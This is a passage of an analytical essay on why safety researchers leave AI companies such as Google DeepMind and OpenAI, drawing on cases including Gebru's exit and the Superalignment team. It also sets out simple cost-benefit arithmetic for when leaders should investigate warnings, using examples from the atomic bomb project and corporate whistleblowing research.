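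*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports better data on researchers, from the data company Zeki. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at 10 companies, leaving out managers and non-technical staff. For each person who left, Anthropic hired 22, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, but about 2 by the third quarter of 2026.

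These ratios are more recent and cover more relevant people, but they depend on hiring as well as departures. If two companies each employ 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year, but one hires 2,200 and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, even though researchers were equally likely to leave either. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has been growing by about 152 per cent a year and DeepMind's by 27 per cent, so growth must account for a good part of the gap between their ratios. The fall in DeepMind's ratio is more informative, but slower hiring could explain some of that too.

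Neither source separates safety researchers from other employees, and their departures would barely change a company-wide figure. If half of a 30-person safety team resigned over an ignored warning, a company with 3,000 employees would lose 0.5 per cent of its staff.

The figures also don't show why people left. Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the recent departures, including rivals' cash offers, valuable shares in companies about to go public, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and low morale. None of these reasons is an ignored safety warning, though five people can't speak for everyone who left. Zeki's researchers think stricter publication rules may have weakened DeepMind's appeal. The rules reportedly made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in a product, so they may have removed one way to raise concerns. But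 around the same time, the company was moving researchers from open-ended science to its commercial Gemini models, and many of them had joined to do the science.

The AI figures therefore fit two explanations equally well, that researchers leave because they are ignored or that they leave for money or more interesting work. To tell the two explanations apart, a company would need to record who raised a concern, what answer they got and whether they were still there a year later. It could then compare people whose concerns it had examined and rejected with people who never got an answer.

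### What a company loses with a researcher

Shahi estimated that recruiting and training a new garment worker cost about $300. An AI company must also pay to replace an evaluator who leaves, but its larger losses are harder to estimate in dollars.

A researcher who leaves takes knowledge of the system with her. She may remember that the model once got halfway through a long task before failing, that a colleague fixed a faulty test in March without rerunning the old results, or that one reassuring score depends on a setting nobody wrote down. Without that knowledge, her successor can read the files but won't know which ones to distrust.

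The company may also lose the trust of outsiders. Regulators, customers and other researchers can't inspect a model themselves, so they rely partly on the reputations of the people who do. If a respected evaluator leaves without explanation, they and potential recruits have to guess whether she was ignored or got a better offer, and some will assume she was ignored.

Colleagues may follow a researcher who leaves. Soon after John Jumper moved to Anthropic, so did Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with him at DeepMind on the protein-structure system AlphaFold. According to Zeki, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left DeepMind. Several of them may have left because the company had reassigned most of the paper's authors to other projects in the year before July 2026, so the departures should not all be attributed to Jumper's. Leaders estimating the effect of losing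 one researcher should still allow for the chance that two more will follow.

Finally, the group that makes the decision loses someone who disagreed with it. Bashshur and Oc describe a study of 86 decision-making teams in American hospitals, in which teams with more dissent made better decisions, provided that members believed the dissenters were loyal to the team. Dissent also causes friction and can damage a group's performance. But a leader can't easily replace a sincere dissenter by telling someone else to object. In an experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, a sincere dissenter improved a group's thinking more than someone the group knew was playing devil's advocate.

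### Ten people and a release decision

A group's judgement can change when a dissenter leaves, even if nobody in the group changes their mind. Suppose ten people advise on the release of a model, and each rates their concern from 1 to 10, with one person at each number. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth ratings, is 5.5.

Now the three most worried people, at 8, 9 and 10, resign because nobody answered their warnings. The remaining seven are at 1 to 7, with a median of 4. If the company delays a model's release whenever more than half of its advisers are at 5 or above, the original ten would have voted six to four to delay. The remaining seven vote four to three to release, even though the model is as dangerous as it was before.

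Departures do not always have this effect. If people leave for reasons unrelated to how worried they are, the median stays the same on average. If the three least worried people leave because a rival pays better, it rises to 7. The problem arises when people leave because they were ignored, since those a leader ignores about safety are mostly the worried ones.

Hiring replacements doesn't necessarily repair the damage. If the company fills the three places with people at 4, close to the interviewers' own views, the median stays at 4. The person at 7, who used to have three colleagues more worried than she was, is now the most worried person in the group. She may start to look like an extremist, or to wonder whether she is one. If she and the people at 5 and 6 also leave, the median of the remaining original members falls to 2.5.

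The drop from 5.5 to 4 happened only because the three people left, so it is no evidence about the model. They may have been far too anxious, and 4 may be nearer the truth, but a leader who sees only the 4 could easily mistake it for growing confidence. It would be better to ask how the views of those who stayed have changed, and in this example they haven't.

The three may also take their concern to a competitor. Zeki found that, of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. If worried people gather at one company, it may become more cautious while its rivals become less so, and those who left no longer have a say over the model they warned about. Whether the public ends up safer depends on which company builds the more dangerous model.

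The group's judgement can shift even if the three don't resign. If they stay but stop speaking up, as the Dutch survey suggests they might, the company's retention rate is 100 per cent, but the leader hears only from the people at 1 to 7. The median of the views he hears is again 4.

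## Why did safety researchers leave Google and OpenAI?

Some safety researchers have publicly explained why they left, which retention figures can't show, and their former employers have sometimes replied. Four cases at Google and OpenAI between 2020 and 2026 left an unusually full public record. In two of them, leaders had agreed to something important that the researchers wanted, so not every case is well described as a company ignoring warnings.

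### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became one of the main people behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI's charter promised that if another organisation came closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Staff called the promise the merge-and-assist clause. When Microsoft prepared to invest in OpenAI in 2019, Amodei wanted to be sure that the deal would not weaken the clause.

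The most detailed account comes from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026 and quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Amodei gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. He recalled thinking that OpenAI had betrayed 80 per cent of its charter. According to the New Yorker, Altman denied that the provision existed, even though Amodei read it aloud to him, and Amodei had to get a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

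Months later, according to Amodei's notes, Altman told him and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying so. A person briefed on the meeting said Altman then denied making the claim. Altman recalls accusing the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic. In a Bloomberg interview, *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), Dario Amodei said that he and OpenAI's leaders had disagreed about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He pointed out that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he no longer trusted the leaders' honesty or motives and saw little point in arguing with them. In an earlier interview reported by The Decoder, he also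 said that he left over the leaders' sincerity, not technical disagreements.

The journalist Keach Hagey has described a more ordinary workplace conflict. According to The Decoder's summary of her account, Amodei tried to limit Greg Brockman's influence over the GPT work and repeatedly felt sidelined. He thought he was getting too little recognition, and his colleagues left him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. Both accounts could be true. Someone left out of important meetings also has less chance of changing safety decisions, and may find it hard to separate the two grievances.

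Amodei has run a competitor of OpenAI since he left, so he has an interest in how people remember the split. Much of the New Yorker's account also relies on his own notes. The magazine acknowledged that these notes contain no conclusive proof, only a series of incidents that might each seem minor. But the dispute over Microsoft's veto could have been settled by reading the contract, without anyone having to judge risk. That may be why it hurt trust more than an argument about AGI would have.

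OpenAI lost several of the people behind its most important models, and they founded Anthropic, which became one of its main rivals. According to the documentary *Inside Anthropic* (2026), all seven co-founders were still at the company in 2026. The film quotes Altman as saying that he mostly trusts Anthropic, despite their differences.

### Google and the disputed paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. Gebru was well known for a 2018 study which found that facial-recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time, but made hardly any errors with white men. Other researchers envied the team for work that often challenged mainstream AI practice, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). In 2020 Gebru, four Google colleagues and some outside researchers wrote a paper that raised concerns about the environmental impact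 and biases of large language models, which Google was developing.

Gebru described what happened next in an email to colleagues, which Platformer published in full with Google's version of events in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months the policy staff gave her no feedback. Then her manager's manager called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. When she asked who had objected and why, she learned that her manager could read her a confidential document but could not tell her who had contributed to it. She answered the criticisms in writing and, by her account, received only another order to retract.

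Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for review one day before their deadline, although Google requires two weeks, and had then submitted it to a conference without waiting for the reviewers. A team from several departments later reviewed it, decided that it fell below Google's standard for publication and told the authors why. Dean said that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research showing that they could be far more efficient, and that it discussed bias without covering recent work on reducing it. He added that Google had approved dozens of other papers by Gebru and her co-authors.

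The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. An author can send a draft to 30 colleagues and still be late for the formal review. Dean wrote in his email that someone at Google had approved the paper for submission, and a group of dissenting Google employees said the same in a statement reported by Information Age. They disagree about whether that approval should have been enough. Dean's strongest point is the missed deadline. His criticisms of the content are weaker grounds for a retraction, because authors can usually add missing references when they revise a paper.

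Gebru then sent two emails. In the first, to Megan Kacholia, her manager's manager, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made its reviews more transparent in future. If Google refused, she would agree on a date to leave. In the second, to an internal list for women in her part of the company, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity "because it doesn't make a difference" and suggested looking for outside pressure on Google instead. Her estimate of *p*, the chance in the earlier arithmetic that speaking up inside would work, had fallen close to zero.

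Kacholia replied that Google would not meet the conditions and accepted her resignation. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, Kacholia added that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", because parts of the second email were inconsistent with what Google expects of a manager. Gebru wrote on Twitter that she had not resigned, but had set conditions and promised to discuss them after her holiday. Vice reported that her manager, Samy Bengio, did not know of any resignation. Dean told staff that Google accepted and respected "her decision to resign".

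Gebru had said she would leave Google under some conditions, but she had proposed to settle the date later. Google ended her employment at once, citing an email she had sent to colleagues. Whether or not she had resigned, anyone at Google could see that a manager had written a harsh message about the company and lost her job within days. Gebru believed Google intended this as a warning to others.

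Google's chief executive promised to review how Gebru had left, according to The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*. At least two employees resigned over her departure, including Vinesh Kannan and David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years, AI News (2021) reported. In February 2021 Mitchell announced that Google had fired her too, Fortune (2021) reported. The timing alone can't show why Google fired Mitchell, although losing both leaders of a team within three months looks like a purge.

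### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, led the team. OpenAI said it had no solution to this problem, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the computing power AI researchers need for their experiments, and it is expensive and scarce. Leike later told the New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool".

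*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that share. OpenAI sets compute budgets every quarter and lets researchers ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the New Yorker that it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it reserved its better hardware for work that made money.

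The promise was so vague that people could reach very different conclusions about whether OpenAI kept it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023. The promise could mean 20 units in each of the four years, 5 units a year, or very little until the last year. If the company's total then doubled to 200 units, 5 units would be only 2.5 per cent. The 1 to 2 per cent reported in the New Yorker is therefore closer to the second reading than it first appears. But researchers deciding whether to stay at OpenAI had good reason to expect more. The New Yorker reports that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

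Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, though one said it had existed from the start. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing. He had collected about 70 pages of internal messages to show that Altman and Brockman should not be running the company. When staff rebelled, he said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The sources told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win it more compute. His absence left Leike in much the same position as the restaurant managers who lacked resources, whose staff tended to leave when they spoke up.

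Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024, the first of that year's well-known departures. He said he had gradually lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that two days later he explained that he had disagreed with the leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Goldman (2024), he ended by telling the remaining employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

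Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI should do more safety work as its models became more capable. They favoured careful testing of current models over theoretical work on future ones, and wanted safety research and product development to inform each other. This position deserves to be taken seriously, because tests on real models produce evidence quickly, while research on superintelligence may turn out to address the wrong system. But they did not explain what had happened to the 20 per cent. OpenAI closed the team ten months after announcing it and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work. It then set up a committee to advise on safety decisions, led by board members including Altman.

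The departures continued. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. John Schulman, another co-founder, was among those who had left. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," Kokotajlo said. He also thought that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about risk, a complaint that resembles Gebru's.

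Fourteen of the 30 people left in about eight months, whereas about four would have left at the annual rate of roughly 18 per cent that SignalFire's figures imply for OpenAI as a whole. Ordinary turnover probably can't explain the gap, even if the count is off by several people. But the count is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety. Some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar research. Kokotajlo suspected that the others who left shared his reasons but said he couldn't speak for all of them. Schulman or any of the rest may have left for a different reason.

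An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and thought rigorous debate about risk was crucial. Several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought at the time that AGI was decades away and that its dangers were exaggerated. A leader who agreed with them could have moved compute from Superalignment to current models without being careless about safety, but he should have said that he no longer believed in the promise.

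In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), politicians asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20 per cent commitment. On 1 August Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", as Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reports. He presented this as the commitment made the previous July, but that commitment had been for the Superalignment team's work. The new version is easier to meet, because safety work across the company could include testing products before their release.

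A week later, Senator Warren's office (2024) also wrote a letter, raising a complaint much like the evaluator's in the invented case. The office quoted a former employee who said release dates had made OpenAI's safety work "rushed and not very solid", and asked who at the company could veto a release and when someone else could overrule them.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, working on how the company built and priced its models and on its early safety policies. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she resigned on 9 February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished.

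Hitzig warned about what advertising would do to OpenAI over time. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose. She argued that advertising based on these conversations could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and votes on its policies, then weakened those commitments as it came to depend on advertising.

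OpenAI had already answered part of this. When it announced the advertisements in January, it said it would label them clearly and keep users' conversations private (Fortune, 2026). It also promised to put them below ChatGPT's answers and not to let them influence those answers. The company has a reasonable case for advertising, which Hitzig partly accepted. Running AI models is very expensive, and the best subscriptions cost $200 or more a month, so advertising can fund access for people who can't afford them. But Tangermann points out in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman himself had called advertisements a "last resort" two years earlier.

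Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles, but she doubted that later ones would, because the company would have strong financial reasons to override its own rules. OpenAI could not answer this objection by repeating its principles. It would have had to show what would stop it from abandoning them.

She suggested three alternatives to unrestricted advertising. Businesses that use AI for work they once paid employees to do could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural areas. OpenAI could accept advertising but give an independent board, including representatives of users, binding control over how it uses their conversations. Or users could put their data in a trust or cooperative that has a legal duty to act in their interests. Her example was MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members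 decide case by case whether researchers may use their health data.

Her essay does not mention raising these ideas inside OpenAI. She may have argued for them for months, or she may have thought that would be pointless. Scripps News asked OpenAI about her resignation and got no reply. The outlet grouped her departure with that of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic at about the same time, but their statements that week don't establish that they left for the same reason.

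### Ignored warnings, broken promises and disputes over direction

Gebru's departure comes closest to following a dismissed warning, though "dismissed" is disputable because Dean said that reviewers had examined the paper. Neither side describes a conversation in which Gebru could answer the reviewers and hear back from them. If both accounts are broadly right, Google examined the warning but did not engage with her about it. Her case also differs from that of the invented evaluator because she wanted to publish. A leader could have accepted everything in the paper, changed Google's models accordingly and still not wanted Google's name on the paper.

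Leike left after OpenAI failed to provide the compute that his team understood it had promised. More compute might not have kept him, because he said he disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. How a company divides its compute is a good sign of its priorities, so Leike may have seen each refused request for compute as further evidence that OpenAI had changed direction, while the executive who refused may have thought he was only managing a shortage.

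The Anthropic founders also left after a broken promise, but that promise concerned the terms of an investment, not resources. Hitzig left over a disagreement about the company's direction, and nothing in her essay shows that a leader ignored her. Sutskever's departure is harder to classify. He took his concerns about Altman to the board, which had the power to act and did, but the staff reversed its decision. Saying that he left over compute would be a guess. Mitchell did not choose to leave, so her case can't show why researchers quit.

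The warnings were mostly about judgement or direction rather than broken rules. In one exception, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. The New Yorker reports that Altman did not mention the test to the board of directors during many hours of briefing, and that one director learned of it when an employee took her aside after a meeting. The employee had to raise it this way even though warnings about broken rules are the easiest to check.

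Amodei and Kokotajlo both said they left because they had lost trust. This complicates the advice to give researchers a reasoned answer, because someone who doubts the leader's honesty will discount the reasons. Agreeing with a researcher can make things worse if the leader doesn't follow through. The 20 per cent promise seems to have kept people at OpenAI for a while, but it also gave them a figure to compare with what they received. A smaller promise might have worked better if the team could have checked it every quarter.

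Threatening to leave has also worked at OpenAI. The New Yorker describes an early plan to get governments to compete to fund the company, which executives dropped after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who was appalled by the plan, thought Altman cared more about losing staff than about the argument that it might cause a war between great powers. Brockman says he wasn't serious about the plan. If Hedley was right, the employees got the decision they wanted but learned that threatening to resign worked better than arguing.

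### The people who say nothing

These cases are well known because somebody spoke about them publicly. Researchers who leave over safety have more reason to explain themselves than researchers who leave for money, so public statements will tend to make departures over safety look more common than they are. Suppose 100 researchers leave AI companies, 20 of them over safety. If half of those 20 publicly explain why, but only one in 20 of the others does, 10 of the 14 public explanations will be about safety. Someone relying on those explanations would conclude that about 70 per cent of departures were over safety, when the true figure was 20 per cent.

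Fear can distort the record in the opposite direction. Kahn's sources at OpenAI stayed anonymous because they were afraid of losing their jobs or their shares, and until May 2024, under the company's exit agreements, anyone who criticised it after leaving could lose their shares. Altman said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but people who signed couldn't have been sure it never would. Some of those who left without commenting publicly may therefore have had the strongest complaints. Nobody outside the company can tell how far the two distortions cancel out.

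People who speak publicly also choose which reasons to give. Someone who resigned partly over safety and partly over a lost promotion will probably mention safety, and may believe it mattered more. Companies may also keep quiet about a former employee's conduct to protect her privacy or avoid a lawsuit.

The record contains almost nothing about the researchers who stayed. Kokotajlo said he still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI. Some of them may have raised the same concerns as Leike and received an answer that satisfied them. Others may have received no answer and stayed because they thought they could do more good inside the company, or because they had no better offer.

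## How can a leader examine a warning that may be wrong?

A leader rarely knows whether a warning is right when he receives it. He can't stop work for every warning, but if he acts only when he is convinced, he will dismiss nearly all of them, including some that are right. He needs much less evidence to justify investigating a warning than stopping the project, so he can look into it seriously even if he isn't convinced.

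### Two thresholds

Some simple arithmetic shows how large the difference is. (The letters *p* and *c* have new meanings here.) Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, and *H* the harm that follows if it is right and nobody acts. An inquiry costs *c* and has a chance *q* of finding a real problem in time to prevent the harm. Stopping the project costs *D* and prevents the harm for certain. An inquiry is worth its cost when

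*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*,

and stopping is worth its cost when

*p* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose the harm would be $500 million if the warning is right, and stopping the project would cost $50 million. An inquiry would cost $1 million and have an even chance of catching a real problem. The head of the project should then investigate if the chance that the warning is right is above 0.4 per cent, but stop the project only if it is above 10 per cent.

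If he puts *p* at 2 per cent, the inquiry prevents $5 million of harm on average and costs $1 million, so it is worth $4 million. Stopping would prevent $10 million of harm on average but cost $50 million. Being 98 per cent sure that the evaluator is wrong therefore justifies a decision not to stop, but not a refusal to hold an inquiry.

Dividing the second threshold by the first gives *q* × *D* / *c*, which is 25 here. This ratio does not depend on *H*, so a leader who thinks the evaluator exaggerates the harm should raise both thresholds by the same proportion, and the threshold for stopping will still be 25 times the threshold for investigating. The ratio falls only if inquiries cost more or become less reliable, or if stopping costs less.

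The cost of an inquiry includes any delay it causes. If this one would delay the release by four days, at $1 million a day, *c* rises to $5 million and the threshold for investigating rises to 2 per cent. The inquiry would then only just pay for itself. The head of the project would do better to choose an inquiry that can be finished before Thursday, such as running a few of the dropped tasks over the weekend.

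Dismissing the warning can also discourage later ones, because colleagues notice what happened to the first. If three people keep quiet as a result, and each had a warning worth as much as the evaluator's, the company loses another $12 million. But if staff see that every message sets off a full inquiry, they may send weaker ones. A warning with a 0.1 per cent chance of being right justifies only $250,000 of inquiry, so spending $1 million on each of 16 such warnings would waste $750,000 each time, or $12 million in total. An hour's reading and a short reply would be enough for most of them.

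### Inquiries that get it wrong

The formula overstates the value of inquiries because it leaves out false alarms. Of 10,000 warnings like the evaluator's, 200 would be right, and inquiries would catch 100 of these. If inquiries also report a problem in 5 per cent of the cases where there is none, they add 490 false findings, and only about 17 per cent of all findings are real. That is still above the 10 per cent needed to justify stopping, but after counting the cost of stopping each time, the average inquiry is worth about $1 million instead of $4 million.

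If the false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, only 9 per cent of findings are real, so the company should not stop because of a single finding. The inquiry is then useful only if a finding leads to a closer look, since otherwise no result could change the decision. Before commissioning an inquiry, a leader should ask what they would do differently after each possible result.

A clean result is also less reassuring than it sounds. If inquiries miss half of all real problems, a clean result lowers *p* from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent, which is still above the threshold for investigating. By the formula, the leader should order a second inquiry and, if that is also clean, a third, but not a fourth. In practice, a second examiner who repeats the first one's tests will probably miss the same problem, so a second inquiry is worthwhile mainly if it tests the model differently.

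### When nobody agrees on the numbers

The head of the project and the evaluator will probably disagree about *p*, since that is usually what they are arguing about. If one says 20 per cent and the other says 0.5 per cent, they will disagree about whether to stop the project, but both estimates are high enough to justify an inquiry.

If he says 0.1 per cent, he should consider how sure he is of that figure. If he gives her estimate of 20 per cent even a one-in-fifty chance of being right, that alone brings *p* up to 0.4 per cent. He could justify refusing an inquiry only if he were almost certain that his judgement of the model was better than hers, even though he cancelled its longest tests.

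They may also disagree about whose harm counts. Suppose a break-in would cost the public $500 million, but the company would have to pay only $50 million of it. A leader who counts only the company's losses would investigate only if *p* was above 4 per cent, and would stop only if disaster was certain. He would refuse the evaluator's inquiry even though his arithmetic was correct. *H* has to include harm to people outside the company if the decision is to protect the public.

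People disagree about the monetary value of some harms, but a leader seldom needs an agreed value to decide whether to hold an inquiry. With *p* at 2 per cent, the $1 million inquiry is worthwhile if the harm would be more than $100 million, and people who could never agree on the value of a hundred lives may easily agree that it exceeds that amount. Deciding whether to stop the project needs a closer estimate. The formula fails if someone claims that the harm would be unlimited, as some people would say of human extinction. Both thresholds then fall to zero, so any claim that a project could cause extinction, however far-fetched, would be enough to stop it. Leaders then need another way to decide how small a chance of such a harm is acceptable, and who may accept it on everyone else's behalf.

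Finally, inquiries compete for the same few experts. A company that can easily afford a $1 million inquiry may still have nobody free to do it, since METR could not fill its posts at half a million dollars a year. If expert time is the limit, the company should rank warnings by how much harm an expert can prevent in a week. An inquiry that takes two days and prevents $3 million of harm should come before one that takes two weeks and prevents $5 million. The company should still tell whoever raised the second warning when someone will get to it.

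### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer led a group of American physicists studying whether a fission bomb could set off a much larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that such a bomb would produce heat never before seen on Earth. He worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way.

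Hans Bethe, one of the group's leading theorists, said in a 1982 interview quoted by Nautilus that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He would not have bothered to travel to Michigan, as Oppenheimer did, to discuss it with Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind.

The physicists calculated the risk at once. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the results convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible, and had only looked possible because Teller's assumptions were so pessimistic. Teller, who had raised the alarm, helped to test it. In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314, a user of an online physics forum, Bethe recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whom he called a very good calculator.

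Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an unpublished report in 1943, so the reasoning before the test may have been somewhat different. A fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss is radiation from very hot electrons. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby.

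The three physicists compared the energy gains and losses at a range of temperatures. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose the most dangerous value. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed, and that all the energy released would stay where it was produced. The losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature. A fission bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air tens of metres in radius with at most about 1 per cent of its energy.

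But the margin shrank as the air got hotter. At around 100 billion degrees, the losses were less than three times the gains. The physicists thought other effects would stop the reaction even then, but they admitted a remote possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They also warned that a reaction which died out within a few hundred metres could still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called for more work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, concluded that nothing could make the Earth's air or oceans burn in this way.

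This response was much better than the shuttle managers'. Oppenheimer passed the warning to his superiors even though colleagues doubted it, and good physicists did the calculation straight away and later wrote down what they were still unsure of.

Ord thinks the checking was still not good enough. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project could check the calculations, and the physicists badly wanted their country to have the bomb, which could have affected their judgement. He also doubts that one country, let alone a handful of scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking had been thorough enough.

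He points out that top physicists in the same field later made a serious mistake. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, scientists at Los Alamos assumed one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would add nothing to the explosion. It added more than the other form did, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they predicted.

Mistakes like this limit how much a calculation can reassure anyone. Suppose a calculation shows that a disaster is impossible, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster if it does. The real risk is then about one in a million. Refining the calculation won't do much to reduce that risk, but asking other people to look for mistakes could.

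Even a very small estimated chance of catastrophe can justify a great deal of checking. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, cited an old estimate that the chance of an atomic bomb setting fire to the atmosphere had been slightly less than three in a million. Bethe replied that it had never been a matter of probabilities and was "simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Later physics supports Bethe. But if three in a million had been the best estimate available in 1945, the expected death toll from testing the bomb would have been about 7,000 in a world of 2.3 billion people, not counting the generations who would never have been born.

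Ord suggests two safeguards that were possible despite the secrecy. A "red team" could have built the strongest case against going ahead, including the argument that even a tiny remaining risk was too much. A separate group of physicists could have worked on the problem from the beginning, to see whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons.

### What happens at companies that receive more reports?

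The atmospheric calculation is a single case, chosen because it is famous. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more ordinary warnings. They analysed nearly two million reports submitted through internal reporting systems at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems for other firms.

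A large number of reports doesn't necessarily mean that a company has many problems. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer and less costly major lawsuits.

In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers gave figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. They measured how actively each company used its system, partly by counting reports. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference, had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, they had 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less. Companies that used their systems more actively did not have more reports made to regulators,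 so there was no sign that encouraging internal complaints led to more external ones.

These figures do not show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Nobody randomly assigned companies to receive more reports, and a well-run company may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue. The companies that used their systems most did tend to be more profitable and better governed, which fits this explanation. Stubben and Welch partly answer another objection, that serious misconduct was driving both reports and lawsuits. In that case, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits, but they had fewer.

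The study also differs from the evaluator's case because many of the reports it covered concerned harassment, theft or accounting, where an investigator can often establish what happened. Predicting what an AI model might do is harder, and even when the prediction is right, there may be no lawsuit to count. The safest use of the study is as evidence against the common assumption that a project with many warnings is in worse shape than one where nobody complains.

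Managers may fail to use what they learn from a reporting system. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* describes what happened at MiMedx, an American company, after employees told its officials in November 2016 that it was recording revenue improperly. MiMedx denied the allegations and sued two of the employees. A long internal investigation later found misconduct, and the company had to correct its accounts. The warning could have saved MiMedx some of this trouble only if someone had examined it before the lawyers became involved.

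### Why leaders may need people who disagree with them

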